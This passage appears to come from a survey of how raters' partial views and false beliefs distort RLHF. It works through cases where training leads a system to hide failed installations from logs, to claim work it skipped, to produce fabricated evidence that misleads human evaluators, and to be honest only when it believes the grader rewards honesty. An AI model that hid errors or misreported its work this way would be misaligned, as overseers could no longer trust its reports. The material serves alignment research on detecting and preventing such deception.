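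Their main result, Theorem 4.5, connects the two definitions to RLHF. It assumes that each trajectory always looks the same to the rater, although different trajectories may look alike. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs.

The proof is mostly bookkeeping. For any trajectory, the difference between how good it looks and how good it is equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaging over a policy π gives

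J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. The right side must grow by the same amount, so E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. If E⁺ rises, the best-looking policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen. If E⁻ falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, because J has fallen. The condition that the truly best policy is not also optimal for J_obs excludes ties, in which J_obs would stay the same.

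In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result: a worse policy can win only if the rater's errors favour it by at least as much as it loses in true return. The theorem doesn't establish how often that happens. The best available policy can also look better than it is, so overestimation alone doesn't show that training went wrong.

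Overjustification covers more than excessive explanation. In an example from Lang and colleagues, with numbers added here, a system has four options: A is worth 10, B −100, C 4 and D 2. The rater can't tell A from B or C from D and thinks each possibility equally likely, so A looks worth −45 and C looks worth 3. D has a small risk of leading to B, which rules it out. RLHF therefore selects C, which the rater slightly underrates, and loses the 6 extra points that A would have earned because A looks the same as B.

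### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's most detailed example, a system installs software and leaves a log for the rater to read. It first installs drivers for a graphics card, which always works and adds 1 to the return. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The system can also discard error messages by adding a short instruction to the command. A hidden failure subtracts a further r, which represents how much the rater objects to the hiding.

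If the log confirms the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA, the system either stopped or hid a failure. Let h be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A failure that appears in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding looks better whenever 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which simplifies to

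h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so the AI system gains by hiding errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a log with no error message means a hidden failure. The threshold is high because such a log could still mean that nothing went wrong, which an error message would rule out. The threshold is lower if the rater objects more strongly to hiding, falling to 50% with r = 5. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't appear in the formula, because discarding error messages changes the log only when there is an error.

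The table shows the results when CUDA installs successfully half the time and r = 1.

| Policy | True return | How it looks at 50% suspicion | How it looks at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

At 50% suspicion, RLHF trains the system to hide its errors. Hiding them lowers the true return by 0.5 but raises the rater's overestimate of that return by 1.5, so the policy looks 1 point better than honest logging. At 90% suspicion, honest logging looks best, and RLHF finds the right policy.

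Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by training reward models on the choices of a simulated rater, using different levels of suspicion and different penalties. The system switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the threshold the formula predicted. Because the rater was simulated, this confirms the algebra but doesn't show how suspicious real raters are.

### When a suspicious rater does harm

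Making raters more suspicious works in the table, but not when the installation is unlikely to succeed. With a 10% chance of success, trying to install CUDA openly has an expected return of −2.5, so the system should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. At 90% suspicion, however, stopping looks worth −4.4, because the rater takes the silent log for a hidden failure. An open attempt looks worth −2.5, which is now the best of the three options, so RLHF trains the system to attempt an installation that will probably fail. This is overjustification because, compared with stopping, the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 while the true return falls by 3.5.

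Lowering the rater's suspicion to 50% doesn't help, because the system then tries to install CUDA and hides any errors. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because a hidden attempt leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better one if it succeeds.

In a second example, the system has installed Python and can go on to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success is worth 5 and failure is worth −1. By default the log records only errors, so it looks the same whether the system installed NumPy successfully or never tried. The system can also produce a verbose log that confirms success, but the rater dislikes reading it, which reduces the value of success to 4. If installation works half the time, the expected return is 2 with the default log, 1.5 with the verbose log and 0 if the system stops after installing Python.

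The mistake the system learns depends on how the rater interprets silence. If the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, RLHF trains the system to skip installing NumPy and be credited with installing it. Below 30%, RLHF trains it to produce the verbose log, which proves the installation succeeded but which the rater would rather not read. The quiet installation never looks best to the rater, because skipping NumPy produces the same silence without the risk of an error message. The simulated tests agreed with this threshold except in four settings, where the system chose verbose logging although the theory predicted that it would skip the installation.

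A one-line message confirming success would probably fix the NumPy example, but no change in the rater's attitude would. The white lines in the robot video also worked by changing what the raters saw.

### Which simplifications matter

Real raters are not Boltzmann-rational, and Lang and colleagues add that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. The model also has only one rater. The failures might therefore come from these simplifications.

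The problems caused by these false beliefs don't depend on how the rater decides which ratings to give. Suppose a system can choose A, B or C, where C is best, and the rater can't tell B from C. Choosing C occasionally produces A instead, but choosing B never does. If the rater gives more reward to what looks like B or C than to A, the system does best by choosing B, which always looks that way. If the rater gives it less, the system chooses A. No pattern of ratings can make C earn more reward than both A and B, even if the rater knows about the problem and answers strategically.

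Adding raters doesn't reliably help either. In the installation example, if r and β are both 1, a rater with 50% suspicion prefers a silent log to a logged failure 88% of the time, and a rater with 90% suspicion does so 40% of the time. If each makes half of the comparisons, the silent log is preferred in 64% of them, so the more trusting rater prevails. With other numbers the suspicious rater would prevail, but that can also be harmful, as the example with a 10% chance of success showed.

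If observations are partly random, for example because the log sometimes loses a line, ordinary RLHF no longer recovers G_obs exactly, so we can't use the theorem to predict which policy training will produce. But the calculation in its proof still holds for any two policies, so whenever training produces a policy that is worse than another but has a higher J_obs, at least one of the two failures must have occurred.

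The problem disappears if the rater knows the system's policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly from both, because J_obs then equals J. Suppose the rater knows that the system always tries to install CUDA and hides its failures. The rater can then infer that a silent log means failure and value it at −5. Half the attempts succeed and are worth 11, so the average is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is the true return of the hiding policy. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, since the rater would need to know the policy precisely. For repeated rounds of feedback to achieve the same result, raters would have to learn about the system's new habits as fast as training produces them.

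*RLHS* (2025) objects that the model covers only the interaction itself, so it doesn't count the harm to a user who later acts on a false answer. This omission, like that of direct influence on the rater, probably makes the model too optimistic.

### Testing whether RLHF misleads people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the prediction on people. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the outputs people approved were right.

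The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they first watched how people checked code and found that people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. They therefore based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests available. This imitated human judgement fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 to people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one person and another.

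The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes for each question and a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far more than most people can read in that time. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output, and correct judgements earned higher pay.

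| Task | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval went up in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, people judged the trained system's answers less accurately than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so changes in how often the model was right don't affect it. More approval combined with more overestimation fits the pattern of deceptive inflation, with the untrained model as the reference policy.

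Readers used the full three minutes for answers from before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. Most evaluators, including 90% of the programmers, also got worse at judging the model's work. After RLHF, the model's fabricated evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its mistakes fooled people much less often.

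### A dispute about the evidence

The question-answering results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages to less than a tenth of their average length during training. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. The system therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise one, so the system could learn little except how to sound convincing.

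Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave both models the full story and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result.

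The first author of the original study told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier research had also lacked the full story. That is a weak defence, because those judges had other help in checking the arguments. Chandna and colleagues' evidence also has a gap, because they didn't repeat the part of the experiment with people. Their rerun shows that RLHF can make a system more accurate when the reward model has the relevant text, but it doesn't measure how convincing the remaining mistakes would be to a reader with three minutes.

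The programming result is more reliable, but it also has problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable programs. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits. The reward also came from a rule that the researchers designed to imitate hurried programmers, so the result applies best to raters who check equally little.

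The study is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it normally is. A reward model that can't see the passage is an extreme case of a rater with a partial view, and the system learned roughly what the theory predicts. The effect should be smaller when developers give the reward model the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

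### Later evidence

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines a related effect, indifference to the truth. An indifferent speaker says whatever serves their purpose, without keeping track of the truth as a liar must in order to avoid it. The study tested RLHF-trained versions of two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and concluded that training on people's stated preferences systematically makes models more indifferent. This fits the idea of an observation return, in which the truth of a statement affects the reward only if the rater can detect it. RLHF could therefore produce false statements without making a system more inclined to lie.

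*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning makes a model's honesty depend on what it believes the grader rewards. It compares an early and a late version of a model from the same training process. Some copies of each version were led to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and others that the grader rewarded honesty while leadership demanded that the task be finished. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much larger for the late version, whose rate fell to 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

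A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, showed the same pattern. The experiment manipulated the model's beliefs about the grader rather than the rater's beliefs about the model, so it isn't a direct test of the theory. But it suggests that training can make a model's honesty conditional on reward, which is a particular problem when the grader sees only the log.

To close the gap between what a system does and what its evaluator sees, Li and colleagues trained a second model to read the full trajectory and report any deception. A verifier checked each report and turned the valid ones into penalties. In the CUDA example with 50% suspicion, a penalty of more than 2 points for each hidden failure would make honest logging look best again. On a role-playing task, the method reduced deception by 26% more than the strongest alternative. It also raised the rate of tasks completed without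 deception in a search test and a simulated online shop. The systems had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the verifier was itself a language model that could make mistakes. Li and colleagues prove that honest behaviour can persist despite such mistakes if accurate reports still score higher than inaccurate ones and the penalties still outweigh the gains from deception.

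## False beliefs about how the world works and what the system can do

A rater who sees everything a system did can still be wrong about what will happen next. Raters often judge plans, or short clips that end before the task does, so they have to fill in the rest from their expectations. They can be wrong about the dynamics (what follows from an action) or the system's capabilities (what it will manage to do afterwards).

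Suppose a rater rejects a robot's plan to walk along an icy ledge. The rater may think anyone would slip on that ice, which is a belief about dynamics, or that the ice is walkable but this robot has poor balance, which is a belief about capability. The rating is the same either way, but more training can improve only the robot's balance.

### How a false belief becomes a false value

*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) describes people who avoid a safe shortcut because they wrongly think it is dangerous. A system that learns from their feedback may infer that they like long routes.

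For example, suppose a shortcut and a detour lead to the same place, the detour is six steps longer, and each step lowers the reward by 0.25. The shortcut is safe, so it is better by 1.5. But the rater thinks the shortcut is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 20% chance of a fall, which would lower the reward by 30. This belief implies a 10% chance of a fall and an expected loss of 3, so the detour looks better by 1.5. A Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 1 will choose the detour 82% of the time.

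The learner inverts the choice formula and infers that the detour's return is 1.5 higher than the shortcut's. If it assumes the rater knows the shortcut is safe, only the difference in length can explain the choice, so the six extra steps must be worth 1.5 in total, or +0.25 each. The rater's true value is −0.25 per step. The system will then take the longer route everywhere, even where nobody thinks the shorter one is dangerous.

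A more flexible reward model might do less damage. If it can score individual places, it can keep the penalty of 0.25 per step and add a penalty of 3 for the shortcut. The system then avoids one safe path, as the rater would have. Comparisons between these two routes can't show which explanation is right, but comparisons between other routes of different lengths could. Even the local penalty is a false value. It would stay in the reward function after someone built a railing, because the model learned to penalize the place rather than the risk of falling that the rater feared.

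### Judging an unfinished clip

The standard method assumes that raters judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people also care about the state the system is in when the clip ends. They compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends before the crash, with a clip of a car that escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

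Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the expected return from state s if the system behaves optimally from then on. Q*(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and behaves optimally afterwards. An optimal action has a regret of zero. Raters tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

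Suppose the speeding car could have had a return of 10 but ends the clip in a position where the best possible return is −50. Its regret is 60. The other car starts in a position where the best possible return is 9, loses 1 for the scrape and ends in a position where the best possible return is 10, so its regret is 9 − (−1 + 10) = 0. Regret also excludes luck, so buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

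To test the idea, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who compared short journeys by a simulated delivery van. The regret model's average penalty per choice was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice the person made, and the partial return model about 54%. The regret model therefore describes people's choices better, but neither model predicts single choices well.

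Regret also has a theoretical advantage, because Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on it determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Choices based on partial return can fail to do this when tasks vary in length. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between equally long clips, but it turns a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, so the system does best by never finishing.

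But a rater who judges by regret has to know what optimal behaviour is and where it leads. Knox and colleagues accept that raters with less expertise are less likely to know this. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid. The rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. If the learning algorithm has the real layout and treats the rater as knowing it too, it will infer a large reward at the left edge, where there is nothing of value.

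Going back to partial return doesn't solve this, because people's expectations affect their choices whatever the learner assumes. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse raters who add the future reward they expect to the reward they have seen, while the learner assumes they count only the reward they have seen. Suppose every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states. With unlimited data, the learned reward for each state then equals the future reward the rater expects from it, plus a constant. A chess player who cares only about winning will prefer positions in which the opponent has lost the queen, so the system learns to value capturing queens for its own sake. If the player wrongly believes a sound opening loses, the system learns a low reward for that opening. With longer clips,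 the learned reward mixes the rater's rewards and expectations. Some algorithms try to infer beliefs and rewards together.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the choice between partial return and regret matters less for most chatbots, because the whole answer gets one score. But a rater who compares two pieces of medical advice still has to predict what would happen if someone followed each one.

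### A randomised trial on safe and slippery ground

Shaheen and colleagues tested whether beliefs about dynamics change people's feedback. Their 211 participants planned routes for Elfie the Elf across a grid full of holes, all with the same goal of reaching a cookie without falling. Routes along the edges of the holes were often shorter than routes that kept clear of them.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a grid that looked like either dry grass or ice, and recorded how risky the participant thought the edges were. They then told each participant, again at random, either that the ground was stable and the edges were completely safe, or that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Neither instruction recommended a route. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip while following a plan that ran along the edge.

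Participants gave feedback in three games with five maps each. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, or placed up to five obstacles, which interrupted the plan and forced a new one from that point. The researchers scored the feedback by how close it came to the best routes for slippery ground and how far it was from the best routes for stable ground.

They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the instruction could change the perceived risk, which could then change the feedback. Multiplying the sizes of these two links gives the indirect effect. The direct effect is any influence of the instruction that the risk rating doesn't capture. The table gives the results in standard deviations. A negative effect on feedback means that the safe instruction moved it towards the routes for stable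 ground.

| | Grass ("stable" setting) | Ice ("slippery" setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe instruction's effect on perceived risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Perceived risk's effect on feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Neither interval includes zero, so the data support an indirect effect in both settings. The risk rating appears to account for a little over half of the instruction's total effect (direct plus indirect) on grass and about a third on ice.

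The direct effect has at least two possible explanations. A single five-point question can't capture everything a participant believes about the ground, so some of the influence of belief may appear as a direct effect. Participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people what to do, but the words "BE CAREFUL!" still strongly hint at how to act.

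The evidence for the indirect effect is also weaker than for the total effect, because the researchers randomised the instruction, not the belief. A cautious person might both report more risk and choose longer routes. The analysis controls for participants' earlier answers and behaviour, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of feedback and conclude that switching from comparisons to corrections, for example, would not remove the problem. That is plausible, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the effects are equal. The indirect effects of grass and ice also didn't differ significantly, but the estimated difference was −0.267, with an interval from −0.641 to 0.102, so the true difference could still be large.

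The sample and the task limit how far the result generalises. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates, 97% had ties to Arizona State University, and the average age was 20. The instructions were blunt, while misconceptions about a real road or a medical treatment are usually subtler. The researchers never showed participants a plan being carried out, because the outcome might have changed their beliefs. They also didn't train a reward model on the answers. The trial is therefore evidence that beliefs change feedback, which is the first half of the shortcut example. The support for the second half, where a learner turns that feedback into a false value, is mathematical.

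### Beliefs about capability

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines raters' beliefs about what the system can do. In its main example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a rater who prefers it for that reason may be training a car that drives less well and will eventually go over the edge.

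Their preference model changes one part of the regret model. The rater gives each clip the score

score = Σ γᵗ [Q^π(s_t, a_t) − V^π(s_t)]

where π is the policy that the rater imagines the system following. Q^π and V^π are expected returns under that policy, and the difference in scores goes into the usual choice formula. If the rater imagines an optimal policy, this is the regret model again, apart from the discounting. If the rater imagines a clumsy driver, the cliff road loses much of its appeal.

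The most useful belief for a rater to hold is not always that the system will behave optimally. According to Dandekar and colleagues, it is an accurate belief about the best system that training could produce from the available comparisons. They also prove a limit on how much a mistaken belief can cost. Suppose the rater's estimate of Q is wrong by δ for one action in one state. Then

J(trained policy) ≥ J(best achievable policy) − δ / (1 − γ)

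An error of δ can change the rater's choice only if the wrong action is at most δ worse than the right one. Each visit to that state therefore loses at most δ, and a system that stayed there forever would lose at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ). With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the maximum loss is 20. If the system spends only 5% of its discounted time in that state, the maximum falls to 1.

The proof assumes noise-free comparisons of single steps and a system that follows all of them. It also assumes that the system stores a separate decision for each state, whereas in a neural network a mistake about one state can change behaviour in others. Dandekar and colleagues extend the limit to several errors by using the largest δ, but this works only if each error is in a different state. If a rater underrates the best action by 1 and overrates another action in the same state by 1, the loss can be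 almost 2 per visit.

They then simulated raters who made different assumptions about how often a system acts at random. The system had to cross a small grid with cliffs, and the table shows its average return after training.

| Rater assumes | No random actions | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random actions | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
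| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The accurate belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the 10% column, where the rater did better by assuming a perfect system. A belief closer to the truth isn't always better, since when half the actions were random, assuming 10% were random did more harm than assuming none were. The largest loss came from underrating a perfect system, which cut its return from 7.92 to 1.71. This could happen if developers reuse old comparisons after a system has improved, because the data would still reflect the raters' caution.

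Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants for their experiment with people, and 146 passed the quality checks. They analysed 138 of these, after balancing the three groups at 46 each. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error, for example by overtaking a slow car instead of staying behind it.

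People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015, and p = 0.033 across all three groups). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

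This is weaker evidence than the Elfie trial. The researchers excluded 44% of the participants before balancing the groups, and they used only answers that people reported giving with extremely high confidence. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, without changing their opinion of this car. The group that saw the crash expressed more concern about safety in written comments about the car's skills, which supports the intended explanation. But GPT-4 scored those comments, and unlike Shaheen and colleagues, the researchers did not estimate how much of the effect was due to changed beliefs.

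### Which errors would watching the outcome correct?

Showing raters what happens next works as a remedy when the outcome clearly contradicts their belief. *RLHS* reports a study in which 200 people asked a chatbot about products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. With a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, average satisfaction fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65 after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. With a chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, satisfaction barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71.

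The mistaken beliefs in that study concerned simple facts about a product, and one message could correct them. People who decided not to buy learned nothing further, so those who wrongly rejected a good product never found out.

The rater in the shortcut example has the same problem. If the rater updated correctly, five safe crossings would change their preference, because the estimated chance of a fall would then be just under the 5% at which the two routes look equally good. But the rater keeps choosing the detour, so training makes crossings rare. Shaheen and colleagues make this point about cautious users, who may never let a system attempt the action that would prove them wrong. A rater who wrongly thinks a dangerous path is safe, however, will approve it and eventually see a fall. Outcomes therefore tend to correct overconfidence, though only after an accident, and to leave excessive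 caution in place.

Rare dangers are harder to learn about, even when raters do watch. If the feared fall were ten times less likely and ten times worse, the detour would look just as attractive, but the rater would need to see 55 safe crossings to change their mind. Raters may also fail to update correctly. Shaheen and colleagues cite research on risk which suggests that people often keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence, and a rater can always attribute a safe crossing to luck.

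In one version of the driving game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, a tunnel sends the vehicle to a random exit, and one exit deducts 50 points. A vehicle can therefore make the worse decision and still finish in the better position by luck. A rater who judges by that one outcome will reward the bad decision, so raters may need to see many outcomes of the same choice to correct a false belief about how the environment works. Other outcomes arrive too late or can't be seen at all. Parents who rinse a baby's bottle won't see the surviving bacteria, and if the baby falls ill a few days later, they may blame something else.

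When a rater and a system disagree about everyday physics, the system may be wrong, so not every rater's belief about dynamics needs correcting. *RENEW* (2026) uses people's judgements to repair a system's world model, on the grounds that even infants expect objects to be solid and to persist. If a faulty world model predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, a rater who judges progress towards the goal may prefer that trajectory because it is faster, but a rater who judges whether the movement is physically possible will reject it.

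Showing raters the system at work is the natural way to correct their beliefs about what it can do, but a demonstration goes out of date as training changes the system. Dandekar and colleagues therefore suggest collecting comparisons in rounds and showing raters the current version before each round. The examples have to be representative, since showing only the system's best work would make raters overconfident, which the demonstrations are meant to prevent. Raters also need to know about improvements that training has yet to make, which a demonstration of the current version can't show.

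## Separating what the rater wants from what the rater believes

Showing raters more of what happens corrects some of their false beliefs. A developer could also leave a false belief in place and allow for it when interpreting the ratings. Suppose a rater rejects a safe shortcut for fear of a fall. A learner given information about that fear could subtract its effect and work out how much the rater dislikes a long walk. But a rating doesn't include the beliefs behind it, so the learner needs another source for them.

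### One behaviour, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether behaviour alone can reveal what a person wants. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything about how the person pursues goals, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The person's behaviour is p(R).

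Someone who orders tea every morning could be a rational planner who likes tea, or a planner who always picks the worst option and likes coffee. In general, for any planner p with reward function R, there is a planner −p that treats every reward function as its negative. Given the reward function −R, −p behaves exactly as p does with R, because the two minus signs cancel. The tea drinker might also want nothing at all and order tea by reflex, or want only to do whatever they in fact do.

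For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. More data wouldn't help identify the person's reward function, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

They add a result by Everitt and colleagues about how badly a system could do because of this ignorance. For any policy the system follows, there is a reward function under which its regret (shortfall from the best possible return) is at least half the maximum for any policy and any reward function. Behaviour alone can't rule out that reward function, so the system has no safe choice.

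### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

Applying p to R generates the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. If that program is a million bits long, the reflex explanation adds only a short instruction to ignore the reward function, making perhaps 1,000,100 bits in all, so no other pair can be much simpler. Reversing both signs in a pair also takes only a few bits, so R and −R are about equally simple. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of three bits would favour one sign by only 8 to 1, and that sign might be the wrong one.

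These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest possible code, but they would need to know the right pair already.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would endorse is more complex than the reflex explanation. They argue partly that the endorsed pair has to describe every bias precisely. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Finally, nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from mistakes, despite thousands of years of studying rationality.

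These arguments show that the endorsed pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest way to generate it might be to model what people want and the mistakes they make. A similar argument would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since a list of everything that happens also fits the data. This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't help choose between R and −R.

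Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the reflex explanation among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the reflex explanation, but a learner could then use one bad explanation for half of all situations and another for the rest.

### Assumptions about people

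The conclusion holds only if every planner is a candidate and simplicity is the only criterion for choosing between them. In everyday life, nobody seriously considers that the tea drinker wants coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope, but don't prove, that a few such assumptions and enough data would be sufficient to infer the rest.

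RLHF already makes an assumption of this kind. In the formula for Boltzmann-rational choice, reversing the sign of β and of every return leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

β(G(A) − G(B)) = (−β)((−G(A)) − (−G(B)))

Requiring β to be positive therefore excludes the rater who always prefers the worse option. Few people would object, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt that raters usually want what they choose.

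But assuming that people are rational doesn't separate their wants from their beliefs. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet calling is rational in both cases, given what Alice believes.

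Asking Alice would help in practice, but her answer is also behaviour, and a learner needs assumptions about her honesty and self-knowledge to interpret it. Knowing whether she made her decision by calculating odds or by reading Bob would help too. Either way, the learner needs information about her beliefs that the call doesn't provide.

### What ratings reveal when the beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues analyse the favourable case where the developer knows exactly what the rater believes after each observation. They put the rater's probabilities in a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by the return function G gives the observation returns, B·G. Ordinary RLHF treats B·G as the true return, while a belief-aware learner puts B·G into the choice formula and looks for a G that fits the rater's choices.

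Several return functions may fit. According to their Theorem 5.2, a return function G̃ leads to exactly the same choices as G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant, harmless as before. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs after every observation. Γ adds up the rewards of states to give returns, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some reward function could produce. The ambiguity is the overlap between ker B and im Γ, and no amount of this feedback can remove it.

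If G and G̃ lead to the same choices, then B·G and B·G̃ can differ only by a constant. Once we subtract that constant, the remaining difference between G and G̃ averages to zero after every observation, so it is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because both return functions come from reward functions.

In the CUDA installation example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the system switched off error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. Each has a true return of 11, but we can infer from the ratings only that their average is 11. The table gives three return functions that fit the ratings equally well. All three keep the true returns for failures and for stopping early. The installation succeeds half the time, and the penalty for hiding a failure is 1.

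| Return for success with errors logged | Return for success with errors hidden | Expected return of logging | Expected return of hiding | Policy the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (true) | 11 (true) | 3.5 | 3.0 | Log errors |
| 21 | 1 | 8.5 | −2.0 | Log errors |
| 1 | 21 | −1.5 | 8.0 | Hide errors |

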